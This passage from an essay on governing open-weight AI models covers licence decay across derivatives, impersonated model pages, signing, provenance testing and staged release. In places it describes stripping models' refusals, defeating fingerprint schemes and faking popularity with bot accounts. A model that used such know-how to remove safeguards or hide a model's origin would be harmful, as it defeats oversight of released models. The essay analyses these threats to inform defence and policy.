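The other route can be even easier. By Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's open model was already better at exploiting software flaws than the filtered K3.1 Pro, so anyone who needed the few extra points could use that model without restoring the filtered capability. Moonshot might reply that it intended this. AsiaOne quotes it as aiming not to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", and according to Maier it said that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that standard the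 release may have been reasonable, but because of what other companies had already released, with the filter contributing rather little.

Filtering would matter more where no other open model has the capability. If a developer filters virology out of what would have been the first open model to give serious help with a weapon, an attacker has to pay for the data and expertise to restore it, or wait for another model. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If the lag in biology is similar, another developer could publish an unfiltered model of the same ability within the year. A developer can make the capability expensive to restore in its own model, but how long that protects anyone depends on when a less careful competitor releases a model with the same ability.

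## Whether licences, use policies and names carry trust to later versions

A developer that can't keep a capability out of people's reach can still forbid them to use it. It usually does this with a licence that lists forbidden uses and requires everyone who passes the model on to attach the same list. If such terms are binding, the developer's rules apply to people it has never heard of, and someone who adopts a stranger's derivative knows that the stranger was at least subject to them.

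The terms can be useful even if they don't restrain everyone. A company that sells a product built on someone else's model has customers, money and probably a lawyer who reads licences, so it has good reason to obey even a rule that the developer would struggle to enforce. Researchers who publish their work can be just as cautious. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) studies how easily people can remove models' refusals. The researcher released modified versions of several open models but withheld five based on Google's Gemma 2, because Google's use policy may forbid redistributing them.

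### How terms pass from one person to the next

Copyright lets the owner of a work stop other people from copying it. A licence permits copying on certain conditions, and someone who breaks them may lose that permission. Since copyright applies to everybody, the conditions can apply to people who have never dealt with the owner.

Courts have enforced software licences, at least against defendants with money. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a French appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for breaching the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified software to share their source code.

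AI model licences use the same mechanism to restrict how people use a model. The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), for example, forbid uses such as surveillance or generating misinformation, and Meta's Llama licence incorporates a list of prohibited uses. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that these licences commonly require a downstream application to include the original terms, even if its own code is under a different licence.

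Ordinary open-source licences can't carry a developer's limits on use to later versions. The Open Source Initiative, which decides what counts as an open-source licence, doesn't approve licences that discriminate between fields of use, such as one that forbids military applications. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, explain why a developer can't easily get around this by publishing a separate use policy alongside Apache 2.0, the most common licence for open-weight models. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, doesn't require anyone to accept it, and lists everything people must do when they redistribute the work. A policy that forbids some uses therefore contradicts a licence that already allows them, and the licence will often prevail.

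Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes a usage policy on its website, but neither the licence nor the models' own pages mention the policy. Someone could read everything that came with a Qwen model and not learn that Alibaba objects to their planned use.

### What comes with a popular model

Most models on Hugging Face have a model card, a page on which the uploader describes the model, its intended uses and its limitations. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models as of 11 January 2026:

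| What the model had | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT | 61.4% |
| A use policy | 21.2% |

An adopter can learn nothing about an uploader from the presence of a card, because 498 of the 500 models had one, a pooling outcome in Spence's sense. The content of the card could still be informative, but Chae and colleagues found that safety sections rarely described what the developer had tested or the conditions under which the safeguards had failed. The sections often consisted of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, which a careless developer can write as easily as a careful one.

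Use policies are rarer, so they might distinguish some developers from others. The 21.2% figure excludes Qwen, whose policy doesn't appear with its models. Including Qwen, which made up another 19.2% of the sample, would raise the share to about 40%. Either way, a policy mostly indicates who made the model. Meta and Google attach policies and discuss safety at some length as company practice, while other developers with very popular models do neither.

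Adopters don't seem to favour models with more thorough cards. Among the 500 models, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered safety and related subjects. This doesn't prove that documentation has no effect on popularity, since every model in the sample was already popular and Chae and colleagues counted keywords, which is a crude measure of quality. But the result gives developers who want more downloads little reason to write better cards.

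### What survives when people reuse a model

Permissive licences are an easy test of whether terms carry over to later versions of a model, because they require so little. Someone who redistributes a work under MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause mainly has to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice, which takes a few seconds and doesn't restrict how anyone uses the model.

In *Permissive-Washing*, Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 supply chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. The chains contained 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. Where all three carried one of these permissive labels, 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice.

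They then took the few datasets and models that had both and checked whether the next person had kept the notice:

- Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases, or 27.59%.
- Applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%.

The first figure comes from a small sample. The second may overstate the number of breaches, because an application that fetches a model from Hugging Face each time it runs may not be distributing a copy, and so may not have to include a notice. The chains also leave out the roughly 93% of models on Hugging Face whose uploaders didn't declare their training data.

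Large companies were no better than hobbyists at including licence documents. Jewitt and colleagues found that only seven of 462 permissively labelled models and datasets from 15 prominent verified organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, had both the licence text and a notice. A company doesn't breach its own licence by leaving out the text, but people downstream can't pass on a document they never received. One popular model without the text, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was used in 907 of the applications.

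Carelessness probably explains most of this. Of the applications, which the audit took from GitHub, 74.2% had both the licence text and a notice. Programmers on GitHub conventionally put the licence in its own file, while Hugging Face users usually only pick a label for the model card. The difference suggests that a hosting site can do a lot to improve compliance by changing what it asks uploaders for. The low figures are also weak evidence about whether people would obey a rule against, say, building weapons, because someone who forgets to copy a notice may have no wish to hurt anyone.

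Restrictions on use don't appear to survive any better. In the earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt and colleagues found that in 35.5% of the links from a model to an application, the application's developer removed restrictive terms by using a permissive licence. Where a model had an AI-specific licence with limits on use, the application kept a licence of that kind in only 0.4% of cases. The same doubt applies, since the terms may still bind a user who downloads the model from its original page, but that user could easily install the application without seeing them.

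#### Longer chains of derivatives

Many derivatives are several steps from the original. One person fine-tunes a model, a second merges the result with another model, and a third compresses it to fit on a laptop. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied how far use restrictions remain visible along such chains. They collected records of 2,142,823 models from Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about a million links between models and their derivatives. Of the models at the start of a chain, 1,916 had use restrictions, and these had 133,812 descendants within ten steps.

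The share of descendants showing visible restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps away from the original. At that rate, only about a fifth would still show them after three steps. The restrictions disappeared in all the major model families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public records which terms applied to each descendant. This test is more lenient, since a model that declares a permissive licence in conflict with its parent's restrictions can pass because the conflict is publicly visible. A model fails if it has no recognisable licence or if its ancestors' records are missing or contradictory. After one step, 38% of models passed. The share rose somewhat over the next few steps, then fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven.

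Xu and colleagues emphasise the seventh step, where the share first drops below 20%, and call it the "governance horizon". The first step probably matters more in practice, because most derivatives are only a few steps from an original. An adopter who picks a direct derivative of a restricted model has a less than even chance of finding out its terms.

Licence restrictions lasted better among packages on PyPI, the main library of shared Python code. Starting from packages with strict licences, average strictness fell by about half after one step, then levelled off instead of heading towards zero. A Python package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form, so its origins stay on record. When someone fine-tunes a model, the new weights carry no such list, and the restrictions stay visible only if each uploader repeats them. The comparison is loose because the two measures differ, but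 it suggests that openness alone doesn't explain the loss of restrictions.

A hosting site could automatically copy the parent's terms onto each derivative. In simulations, this did not move the horizon when the site applied the rule to fewer than half of the models without a usable licence, and it helped reliably only when applied to nearly all of them. Many chains have no ancestor with a recognisable licence, so there is nothing to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence, and treating a model as restricted if no ancestor had declared one, worked better. Applying this rule to 75% of the unlabelled models moved the horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average, with results ranging from eight to more than 30.

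In these simulations, a model counts as settled once it has a label, regardless of whether the label is true or anyone obeys it.

### Why a developer can seldom enforce its terms

Xu and colleagues point out that a restriction may still apply in law even when a later version no longer states it. But the law is uncertain, starting with whether the developer owns anything it can license.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't cover model weights. Copyright protects human expression, and a court could easily regard billions of automatically adjusted numbers as purely functional. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that weights might instead qualify for the European database right, which protects the investment in assembling a database even if nobody can claim authorship.

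Whether copyright covers a model's weights matters once the model is passed on. Suppose a developer gives a model to Ann on condition that nobody uses it for surveillance, and Ann passes it to Ben without mentioning the condition. If copyright covers the weights, Ben needs the developer's permission to copy them, and the developer can take action against him even though the two have never dealt with each other. If it doesn't, the developer has only its contract with Ann, because Ben agreed to nothing. The developer can at most complain that Ann failed to pass on the terms, assuming it can find her. Henderson and Lemley conclude that terms of service can bind only people who deal with the company.

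Ann may not be bound either. A contract normally binds her only if she agreed to it, and Chae and colleagues note that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that are placed behind a link without real notice to users. Nearly four in five of the popular models in their sample didn't refer to a use policy. Even a clear agreement might fail in some American courts, which won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect.

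A developer that overcame all this would still have to discover the breach, and it can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models, with a use policy attached, and asking people to acknowledge the safety information when they download a model. This would largely solve the problems of notice and agreement for people who use the official page, but would help much less with detection. A person who intends to break the rules can click "accept" as easily as anyone else, so accepting doesn't show that someone will comply.

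Developers' conduct suggests that they don't expect much from their terms. By late 2024, according to Henderson and Lemley, no developer had gone to court to enforce them, and the only penalties had been suspended accounts. Developers had good test cases, because the terms of open image models almost universally prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, and plenty of people were using the models to do so. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that made such images, but under public law, which doesn't depend on a developer's licence.

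Henderson and Lemley see some benefit in weak enforcement, because companies also use these terms to stop competitors from training on their models' output, and broad prohibitions can discourage good-faith research. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

### Copied names and cards

An adopter who finds a well-known developer's name and a full set of terms on a page also has to ask whether the page is genuine. Writing an honest model card means testing the model and describing the results, but copying the finished card takes a few seconds. This signal therefore takes less effort for a dishonest uploader than for an honest developer, the reverse of what Spence's model requires.

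A case from May 2026 shows how convincing a copy can be. Somebody uploaded an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model to Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the model card matched OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The page stood first in the site's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. It delivered software that stole passwords, and Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it.

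The page's popularity was almost certainly fake. Of the 667 accounts that had liked it, 657 had names following one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. This is a simple form of Douceur's Sybil attack, with one person or group apparently controlling many accounts. A visitor who distrusted the unfamiliar account name and checked the card, the link or the ranking would have found each of them reassuring.

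Impostors can return after their accounts are removed. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious pages posing as small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The pages were spread over seven accounts and had more than 32,000 downloads in total, though not necessarily as many victims. The most popular one contained no model. Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope removed the accounts researchers reported, but 19 more pages appeared within days. Friedman and Resnick's cheater likewise loses nothing by abandoning a name, because the name was free.

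Alibaba's care in making Qwen2 could not have protected these people, because they had not downloaded Qwen2. Alibaba's reputation may even have made things worse. The more a developer does to earn trust, the more an impostor gains by using its name, while using the name still takes almost no money or effort.

A developer's name on a model doesn't guarantee that the developer supplied the file. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that when a developer deletes or transfers its account, somebody else may be able to register the abandoned name. Software that fetches models by name alone could then download the new owner's file from what looks like the same address. The new owner would benefit from the reputation the original developer earned.

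Verification badges are harder to copy. Hugging Face gives one to an organisation that proves it controls a web domain, so an impostor can't get OpenAI's badge without controlling OpenAI's domain. But badges only help if adopters can expect to see them. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that 199 of 6,243 organisations on the site, or 3.19%, were verified. Users could therefore infer very little from a missing badge, since nearly all honest organisations lacked one too. A badge also identifies only the account's owner, and anyone can register a domain. Cryptographic signatures could tie a file to its publisher more securely, but they wouldn't show whether the publisher deserves trust either.

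### Rules that nobody can see being broken

The case for licences and use policies depends on whether they change what people do when a breach would go unnoticed. Suppose 1,000 people download a model with a rule against some harmful use. Perhaps 900 would never want to do it, ten will do it regardless of the rule, and the other 90 would do it if it were convenient and nobody had told them not to. If the rule dissuades 60 of the 90, the number of people who misuse the model falls from 100 to 40. That would help a good deal against spam, but much less against a harm that a single person can cause, because the ten who ignore the rule are probably the most determined.

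Nobody knows how large that middle group is. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse rates for models with more and less complete terms, but acknowledge that cause and effect would be hard to establish. Developers that write careful policies may also build better safeguards and attract different users.

The audits give some reason for pessimism, because people routinely drop notices that take no effort to keep, even where anyone could check. They might take a rule about serious harm more seriously than a formality, but once the rule has been removed from the model's page, it can't influence someone who has never read it. Those who do read it are likely to be the more conscientious users, so much of the burden falls on people who posed little danger anyway.

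Google's policy applied to everyone who used Gemma 2. One researcher withheld five modified versions because of it, but other people had already published versions of the same model with the refusals removed. The researcher was also about to describe the five models in a paper, so sharing them would have been a breach that was easy to spot. The policy forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters", but the researcher had still made the models in private.

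## How those who modify models could earn trust themselves

Licence terms are rules that a developer tries to impose on strangers. People who publish derivatives could earn trust themselves, as DAO workers do, by collecting evidence about themselves that a cheat would struggle to produce. They could sign their files under a lasting name, submit them to independent tests, or put down a deposit that they would lose for proven misconduct. Adopters can also test which model a derivative came from, even without the uploader's cooperation.

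### Signing files under a lasting name

A digital signature relies on a pair of linked keys. The uploader signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, a software industry group, set out a standard way to do this for AI models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

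1. A program computes a hash of every file in the model. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The program lists the files with their hashes and signs the whole list.
3. The uploader publishes the signature next to the model.
4. The adopter recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

The software is free and signing a model takes one command, so the process requires little money or effort from either side. HiddenLayer, which helps lead the project, says NVIDIA is already adopting the standard for its model catalogue.

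An impostor can't produce OpenAI's signature without OpenAI's private key, but they can sign with their own key. The standard accepts bare keys and self-signed certificates, which nobody else has vouched for. The fake Privacy Filter page could therefore have carried a valid signature from its real uploader, and a visitor who checked it with the public key from the same page would have found a match. Adopters have to know in advance whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a version of the tool that helps by checking a signature against a named identity and the login provider that vouches for it. But that identity can be an ordinary email account, which is easy to replace.

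A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, and a valid signature shows whose key signed it. Neither is evidence of how the model behaves. If someone fine-tunes a signed model, the hashes stop matching whether the change improved its Welsh or removed its safeguards. The modifier can then sign the new files, and the new signature will be just as valid. Sharif, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds that signing the files doesn't cover the model's outputs or the origin of its training data.

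Signing is mainly useful for connecting one upload to the next. An uploader who signs 50 derivatives with the same key can build up a record, much as a DAO worker collects tokens for completed tasks on Dework. Signing isn't a costly signal in Spence's sense, because it is equally easy for honest and dishonest uploaders.

### Whether a record is worth anything

ERC-8004, a large experiment with AI agents, suggests that such records can be easy to manipulate when anyone may write them. It is a set of public registries on several blockchains where people can register agents, which are programs that can take actions such as making payments, and review other people's agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 reviews from the registries' launch until May 2026. They found that the median cost of faking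 or destroying a reputation was between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents, depending on the blockchain.

The registry stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can review them from another account. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated fakes, depending on the blockchain. On Base, the worst affected, removing their reviews left 87% of the rated agents with no valid reviews. Each agent's identity is also a token that its owner can transfer to someone else, along with the agent's record.

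Some DAO workers have track records with respected organisations, but people who upload derivatives rarely have a client who checks their work. Downloads and likes are the nearest equivalent, but the fake Privacy Filter page had many of both.

Even a genuine record can make cheating more attractive. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a seller whose reputation brings in business but who can start again after cheating. Suppose the seller could steal half of what customers entrust to them, and values income in the next period at 90% of income now. A steady $1 per period is then worth $10 in total. If a better reputation attracts another $100 of business per period, the seller can steal $50 of it once or keep earning the honest fee:

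- With a fee of $10 per period, honesty is worth $100, so a growing reputation makes the seller less inclined to cheat.
- With a fee of $2, honesty is worth only $20, so a growing reputation makes the seller more inclined to cheat.

This is the simplest case of the model, in which reputations change slowly. An uploader who earns nothing from downloads resembles the seller with the low fee. If they have 100,000 followers who install every update, one malicious release could be worth a great deal to them. They may still value their standing for other reasons, such as finding a job, but a large following doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

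### Finding a derivative's ancestor

An adopter may also want to check the uploader's claim about which model a derivative came from. A derivative starts with its ancestor's strengths and flaws, including any gaps the developer left by filtering the training data. If the uploader names the wrong ancestor, the developer's tests and commitments may not apply to the file.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that works by sending prompts to the models, without access to their weights:

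1. The tester collects about 3,000 random unfinished sentences that have no obvious next word. "To be or not to" would be a poor choice because almost every model continues it with "be".
2. The tester gives them to the derivative, the suspected ancestor and several unrelated models, and records the first word or piece of a word that each model produces.
3. The tester counts how often the derivative agrees with each of the others.
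4. If it agrees with the suspected ancestor more often than with every unrelated model, by a margin too large to be chance, the tester concludes that one came from the other.

For example, a derivative might agree with Qwen on 1,800 of the 3,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 1,200, a gap far too large to be due to chance. If the figures were 1,210 and 1,200, the test would not detect a relationship.

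Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. With more prompts, the test found more real links but also raised more false alarms, because it began to detect similarities that had other causes, such as overlapping training data. The choice of unrelated models mattered even more. With only four, picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real.

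A longer list of possible ancestors also raises the risk of a false match. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* found that older methods became less accurate as the list grew. Its method compares all the candidates together, removes the one closest to the derivative, and repeats this until none stands out. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it identified both 96% of the time and returned 2.1 models on average. Both studies used models with at most 4 billion parameters, so their error rates may not hold for much larger frontier models.

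Other methods look for a fingerprint, a distinctive pattern in a model's weights or behaviour. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) matched all 76 derivatives it tested to the correct one of six families, using patterns in how models refuse requests. Fingerprints based on weights can fade with enough further training. In a comparison of Llama 2 derivatives, *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that one similarity measure fell from 0.998 after fine-tuning on 5 million tokens to 0.505 after 700 billion. Few people could afford that much training, since 700 billion tokens is more than O'Brien and colleagues used to pretrain their models.

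Developers can also put a fingerprint or watermark into the weights, for instance by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its fingerprints survived compression and ordinary fine-tuning. But Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, defeated ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. A fingerprint is therefore good evidence against someone who forgot to credit a developer, but much weaker evidence against someone who tried to hide the model's origin. Some fingerprints also let impostors falsely claim ownership of a model, as *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

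The tester pays for all of this, and sending a few thousand short prompts to a small model costs very little. The uploader pays nothing, so confirming a model's ancestry doesn't signal the uploader's quality. A version of Qwen fine-tuned to write malicious software is still a genuine Qwen derivative. The test also identifies a model's family more reliably than the exact model. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that closely related variants of one model were difficult to tell apart. Even a perfect match would not show who made the file.

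A developer could link a model to a person by giving each recipient a different copy. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) describes a scheme in which a company that wants to offer a model to the public signs an agreement and receives a fingerprinted copy. Other people can then query the company's service and report it if the fingerprint appears without authorisation. The scheme depends on the company identifying itself and running a service that outsiders can reach, so it does not cover someone who downloads freely available weights and runs them at home.

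### Testing the derivative itself

Adopters mostly want to know how the derivative behaves, and the direct way to find out is to test it. Testing the original isn't enough, because even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards. An independent tester would download the derivative, try harmful requests, measure any dangerous skills and look for hidden triggers. The tester would then publish a signed report that includes the files' hash.

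An impostor can copy someone else's report onto their own page, but their files won't match the hash in the report, and any adopter who checks will notice. The same check catches an uploader who submits a safe version for testing and then publishes a different one.

A test can also act as a costly signal, because careless work is more likely to fail. Suppose a test costs the uploader $1,000, passing brings in $1,500 of paid work, and carefully made derivatives pass 90% of the time while carelessly made ones pass 20%. A careful uploader can expect to gain $350 by taking the test (90% of $1,500, minus the fee) and a careless one can expect to lose $700, so only careful uploaders will pay for it.

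If passing is worth $10,000, careless uploaders will take the test too. A pass is still informative, because with equal numbers of careful and careless uploaders, about 82% of those who pass will be careful. But this depends on the tester publishing failures. A careless uploader who can hide failures and resubmit slightly different versions will need five attempts on average to pass. Those attempts will cost $5,000, leaving an average net gain of $5,000.

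#### Who would pay for the tests

Uploaders who choose and pay their own testers create the same conflict of interest that distorted ratings of initial coin offerings. Adopters have better reasons to want accurate results, but each would prefer that another adopter pay. Allen and colleagues describe this problem for shared signalling systems in general. They also list guilds among the institutions that DAOs use, and these may require members to have particular experience or proof of past contributions. A guild of people who modify medical models, for example, could share the cost of testing and expel members whose work repeatedly failed. Outsiders would need some assurance that members weren't just approving one another's models.

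Testing the roughly 200 new Qwen derivatives that appear every day would cost $73 million a year at $1,000 per model. Testing only the 200 most popular models on Hugging Face would cost $200,000 and cover about half of all downloads. However, a new uploader with an excellent but obscure model would have to pay the $1,000 themselves.

Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, encountered this problem with existing tests of AI agents. One test checked the state of a database after the agent had finished, along with a few task-specific requirements, but didn't establish whether the agent had followed every rule. The researchers had to label 388 runs themselves to find out. A derivative that passes a test may likewise misbehave in situations the tester didn't try.

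### Putting money at risk

A deposit gives someone without a reputation something to lose. Unlike an entry fee, it costs honest people relatively little, since they get the money back.

Numerai's *Staking* describes a working scheme for staking money on models. Numerai runs a hedge fund that trades on predictions from participants' models. Participants can stake the company's tokens on their own predictions, and the tokens stay locked until scoring ends. Good scores earn more tokens, and bad ones destroy some or all of the stake. Only staked predictions influence the fund. Nobody receives the destroyed tokens, so Numerai doesn't profit from giving low scores.

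Staking money works well as a signal because someone who submits nonsense has much less reason to risk money on it than someone with a good model. It also relies on an unusually favourable setting, in which the company scores every staked prediction and so notices the bad ones.

Hua and colleagues apply deposits to AI agents, whose misconduct is harder to see. The company that runs an agent makes a precise promise, such as never emailing anyone outside an approved list, and locks up money on a blockchain. Software records the agent's actions and sends the user a signed hash after each one, so the company can't rewrite the record unnoticed. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and puts down a small bond, and an independent verifier examines the record. If the user is right, they get the bond back and a payment from the deposit. If they are wrong, the company gets the bond. The user also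 wins if the company fails to produce a matching record within three days.

In tests on three sets of tasks, the system found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agents kept clearer records. It also reported violations in about 7% of the runs that had none, so honest companies would sometimes lose money.

Friedman and Resnick worried that some authority would have to decide when a player forfeits a deposit. Code can make much of that decision if the rule is precise. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which a provider automatically loses part of its stake after a failed check and can't work again until it replaces the money. The claim "This model contains no code that steals passwords" might be precise enough for such a system, but the public wants to know something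 closer to "This model won't help anyone do serious harm", which isn't precise enough.

#### How large the deposit must be

As with an entry fee, a lower chance of being caught requires a larger deposit. The deposit needed to remove the profit from misconduct is the gain divided by the chance of being caught. If an uploader can gain $50,000 and is certain to be caught and lose the deposit, a $50,000 deposit is enough. If others catch only 5% of misconduct, the expected loss is 5% of the deposit, so the deposit has to be $1 million.

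Gatta and colleagues emphasise that a deposit also costs honest people something, because they can't use the money while it is locked up. The last column below assumes they could otherwise earn 5% a year on it.

| Chance of being caught | Deposit needed | Yearly cost to an honest uploader |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| 80% | $62,500 | $3,125 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| 5% | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
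| 1% | $5,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 0% | No amount is enough | – |

At a detection rate of 80%, close to the best result of Hua and colleagues, a small company could probably afford the deposit. At 5%, the deposit would be too large for hobbyists and most researchers. The companies that could still afford it often already have customers and a legal identity, so they least need a deposit to be trusted.

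Wrongly taking a deposit also becomes a more serious mistake as the deposit grows. If an honest uploader has a 1% chance each year of wrongly losing a $1 million deposit, their expected costs rise by $10,000 a year. They might reasonably decide to publish without a deposit or not to publish at all.

The last row of the table applies to private use. Hua and colleagues assume that the company running the agent installs their recording software correctly. A person who runs a derivative on their own computer can leave the software out, leaving no record to check. With no chance of detection, a deposit of any size costs a malicious person the same as it costs an honest person, so paying it doesn't distinguish them.

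### Choosing among derivatives

For a hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes, the most informative evidence would be an independent test of the exact file it plans to install, with a matching hash. A test of the model's ancestry would show whether the developer's safety work is relevant, and a signature would help confirm that later updates come from the same uploader. The hospital would still need to test each update, because an uploader could turn malicious or make a mistake.

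A deposit would be most useful if the hospital bought a running service from the modifier, since the contract could require proper records. For a downloaded file, the deposit could cover problems with the file itself, such as hidden malware or a false claim about its origin. Anyone can examine a published file, so someone is much more likely to catch these problems than private misuse.

The hospital can ignore any derivative without a test report, so an uploader who wants its custom has a reason to supply one.

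### People who never ask to be trusted

Someone who removes a model's safeguards for their own use has no reason to sign the result, have it tested or put down a deposit. An ancestry test doesn't require their consent, but it does require access to the model, and outsiders can't send prompts to a model on a private computer.

Investigators will often have to trace a harm back to a model and then to a person. The first step is unreliable. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run a model locally can leave labels off its output and can often remove labelling built into the weights. Text may still contain traces of the model that produced it, but *Every Model Leaves a Trace* found that identification became much less accurate on constrained tasks such as rewriting. Even a correct identification might lead only to a model that millions of people have downloaded.

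The protection these mechanisms give the public therefore depends on the share of harmful derivatives that others can trace to uploaders with something to lose. Suppose people make 100 harmful derivatives and publish 40 of them. Testers identify 30 of those, but only five come from uploaders with a valuable reputation or a deposit. The uploaders of the other 25 can return under new names. The share is then 5% of all harmful derivatives, even though the testers caught three-quarters of the published ones.

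Nobody knows how many open-weight models have had their safeguards removed, because the thousands found on Hugging Face are only the ones that somebody could find. Many of their uploaders are easy to detect because they use tags such as "uncensored", but they are harder to deter because they may lose nothing when a site removes their work. People who depend on a following, such as those who sell modified models, probably have the most to lose, while someone planning a single attack probably has almost nothing to lose. Identity checks by hosting sites could give people who publish modified models more to lose, but they wouldn't reach a person who downloads an ordinary model and modifies it at home.

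## The view that release needs gatekeepers

People who modify a model at home have no reason to offer evidence about themselves, but they have to get the model from somewhere. One response is to check them when they get it. A gatekeeper is anyone who can withhold access until a person passes a check, such as the developer, the hosting site or a cloud company that rents out computers to run the model. Governments can require these checks or exclude a model from their market. Checks can reach even people who don't care about being trusted, because they still want the model.

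### Who can do what with a published model

Tse and colleagues base much of their framework on who could realistically misuse open weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups:

| Group | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model as it is, perhaps with published tricks for getting past its refusals |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single server with public tools |
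| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's own team in expertise, data, money and computing |

A professional team can remove the safeguards from a frontier model once and publish the result. Anyone can then download and run it, including ordinary users who couldn't have removed the safeguards themselves. Far more people use models than modify them. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, showed about 410,000 downloads in a month but only three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, although the site may not have recorded every derivative.

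A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to serve some of these groups, but publishing the weights gives the model to all four. Tse and colleagues therefore want open-weight developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced team could get out of it, and to treat a lower level of capability as dangerous.

Suppose a developer scores models' hacking ability from 0 to 100 and considers anything above 60 too dangerous to make available. It might safely offer access on its own servers to a model that scores 50. But if a skilled team could add 15 points by fine-tuning, publishing the weights would let that team raise the score to 65. The developer should then publish weights only for models that score 45 or lower.

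The limit also depends on how well society could withstand the harm, so a model that is too dangerous this year may be acceptable once defences improve. After weighing all this, the developer places the model in one of three zones:

- Green: the risk is acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards. The developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer releases the model in stages, or gives access only to people it has vetted.
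- Red: the model crosses a red line. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

Tse and colleagues recommend choosing a zone by overall judgment rather than by formula. In practice, the developer will usually make that judgment about its own product. Two developers could put the same model in different zones, and one that badly wants to publish has an incentive to choose green.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes something similar. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might give significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open R1 model, updated in the same month, scored higher on general benchmarks. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, those benchmarks don't measure the danger that concerned Anthropic, so R1 may have been safer. But there was no common standard for checking, and they want government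 institutes such as AISI to help develop one.

### Opening a model in stages

Özcan and colleagues would leave most models freely downloadable. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it. Biomedical collections such as UK Biobank already restrict access to approved users and hold them to security standards. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights.

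The AI company Thinking Machines sets out a more gradual approach in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026. A release might go like this:

1. Vetted defenders use the model on the developer's servers to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
2. Some of them fine-tune it there, for example to detect attacks, while vetted safety researchers study its inner workings.
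3. The public gets access to the hosted model, and the developer watches for misuse.
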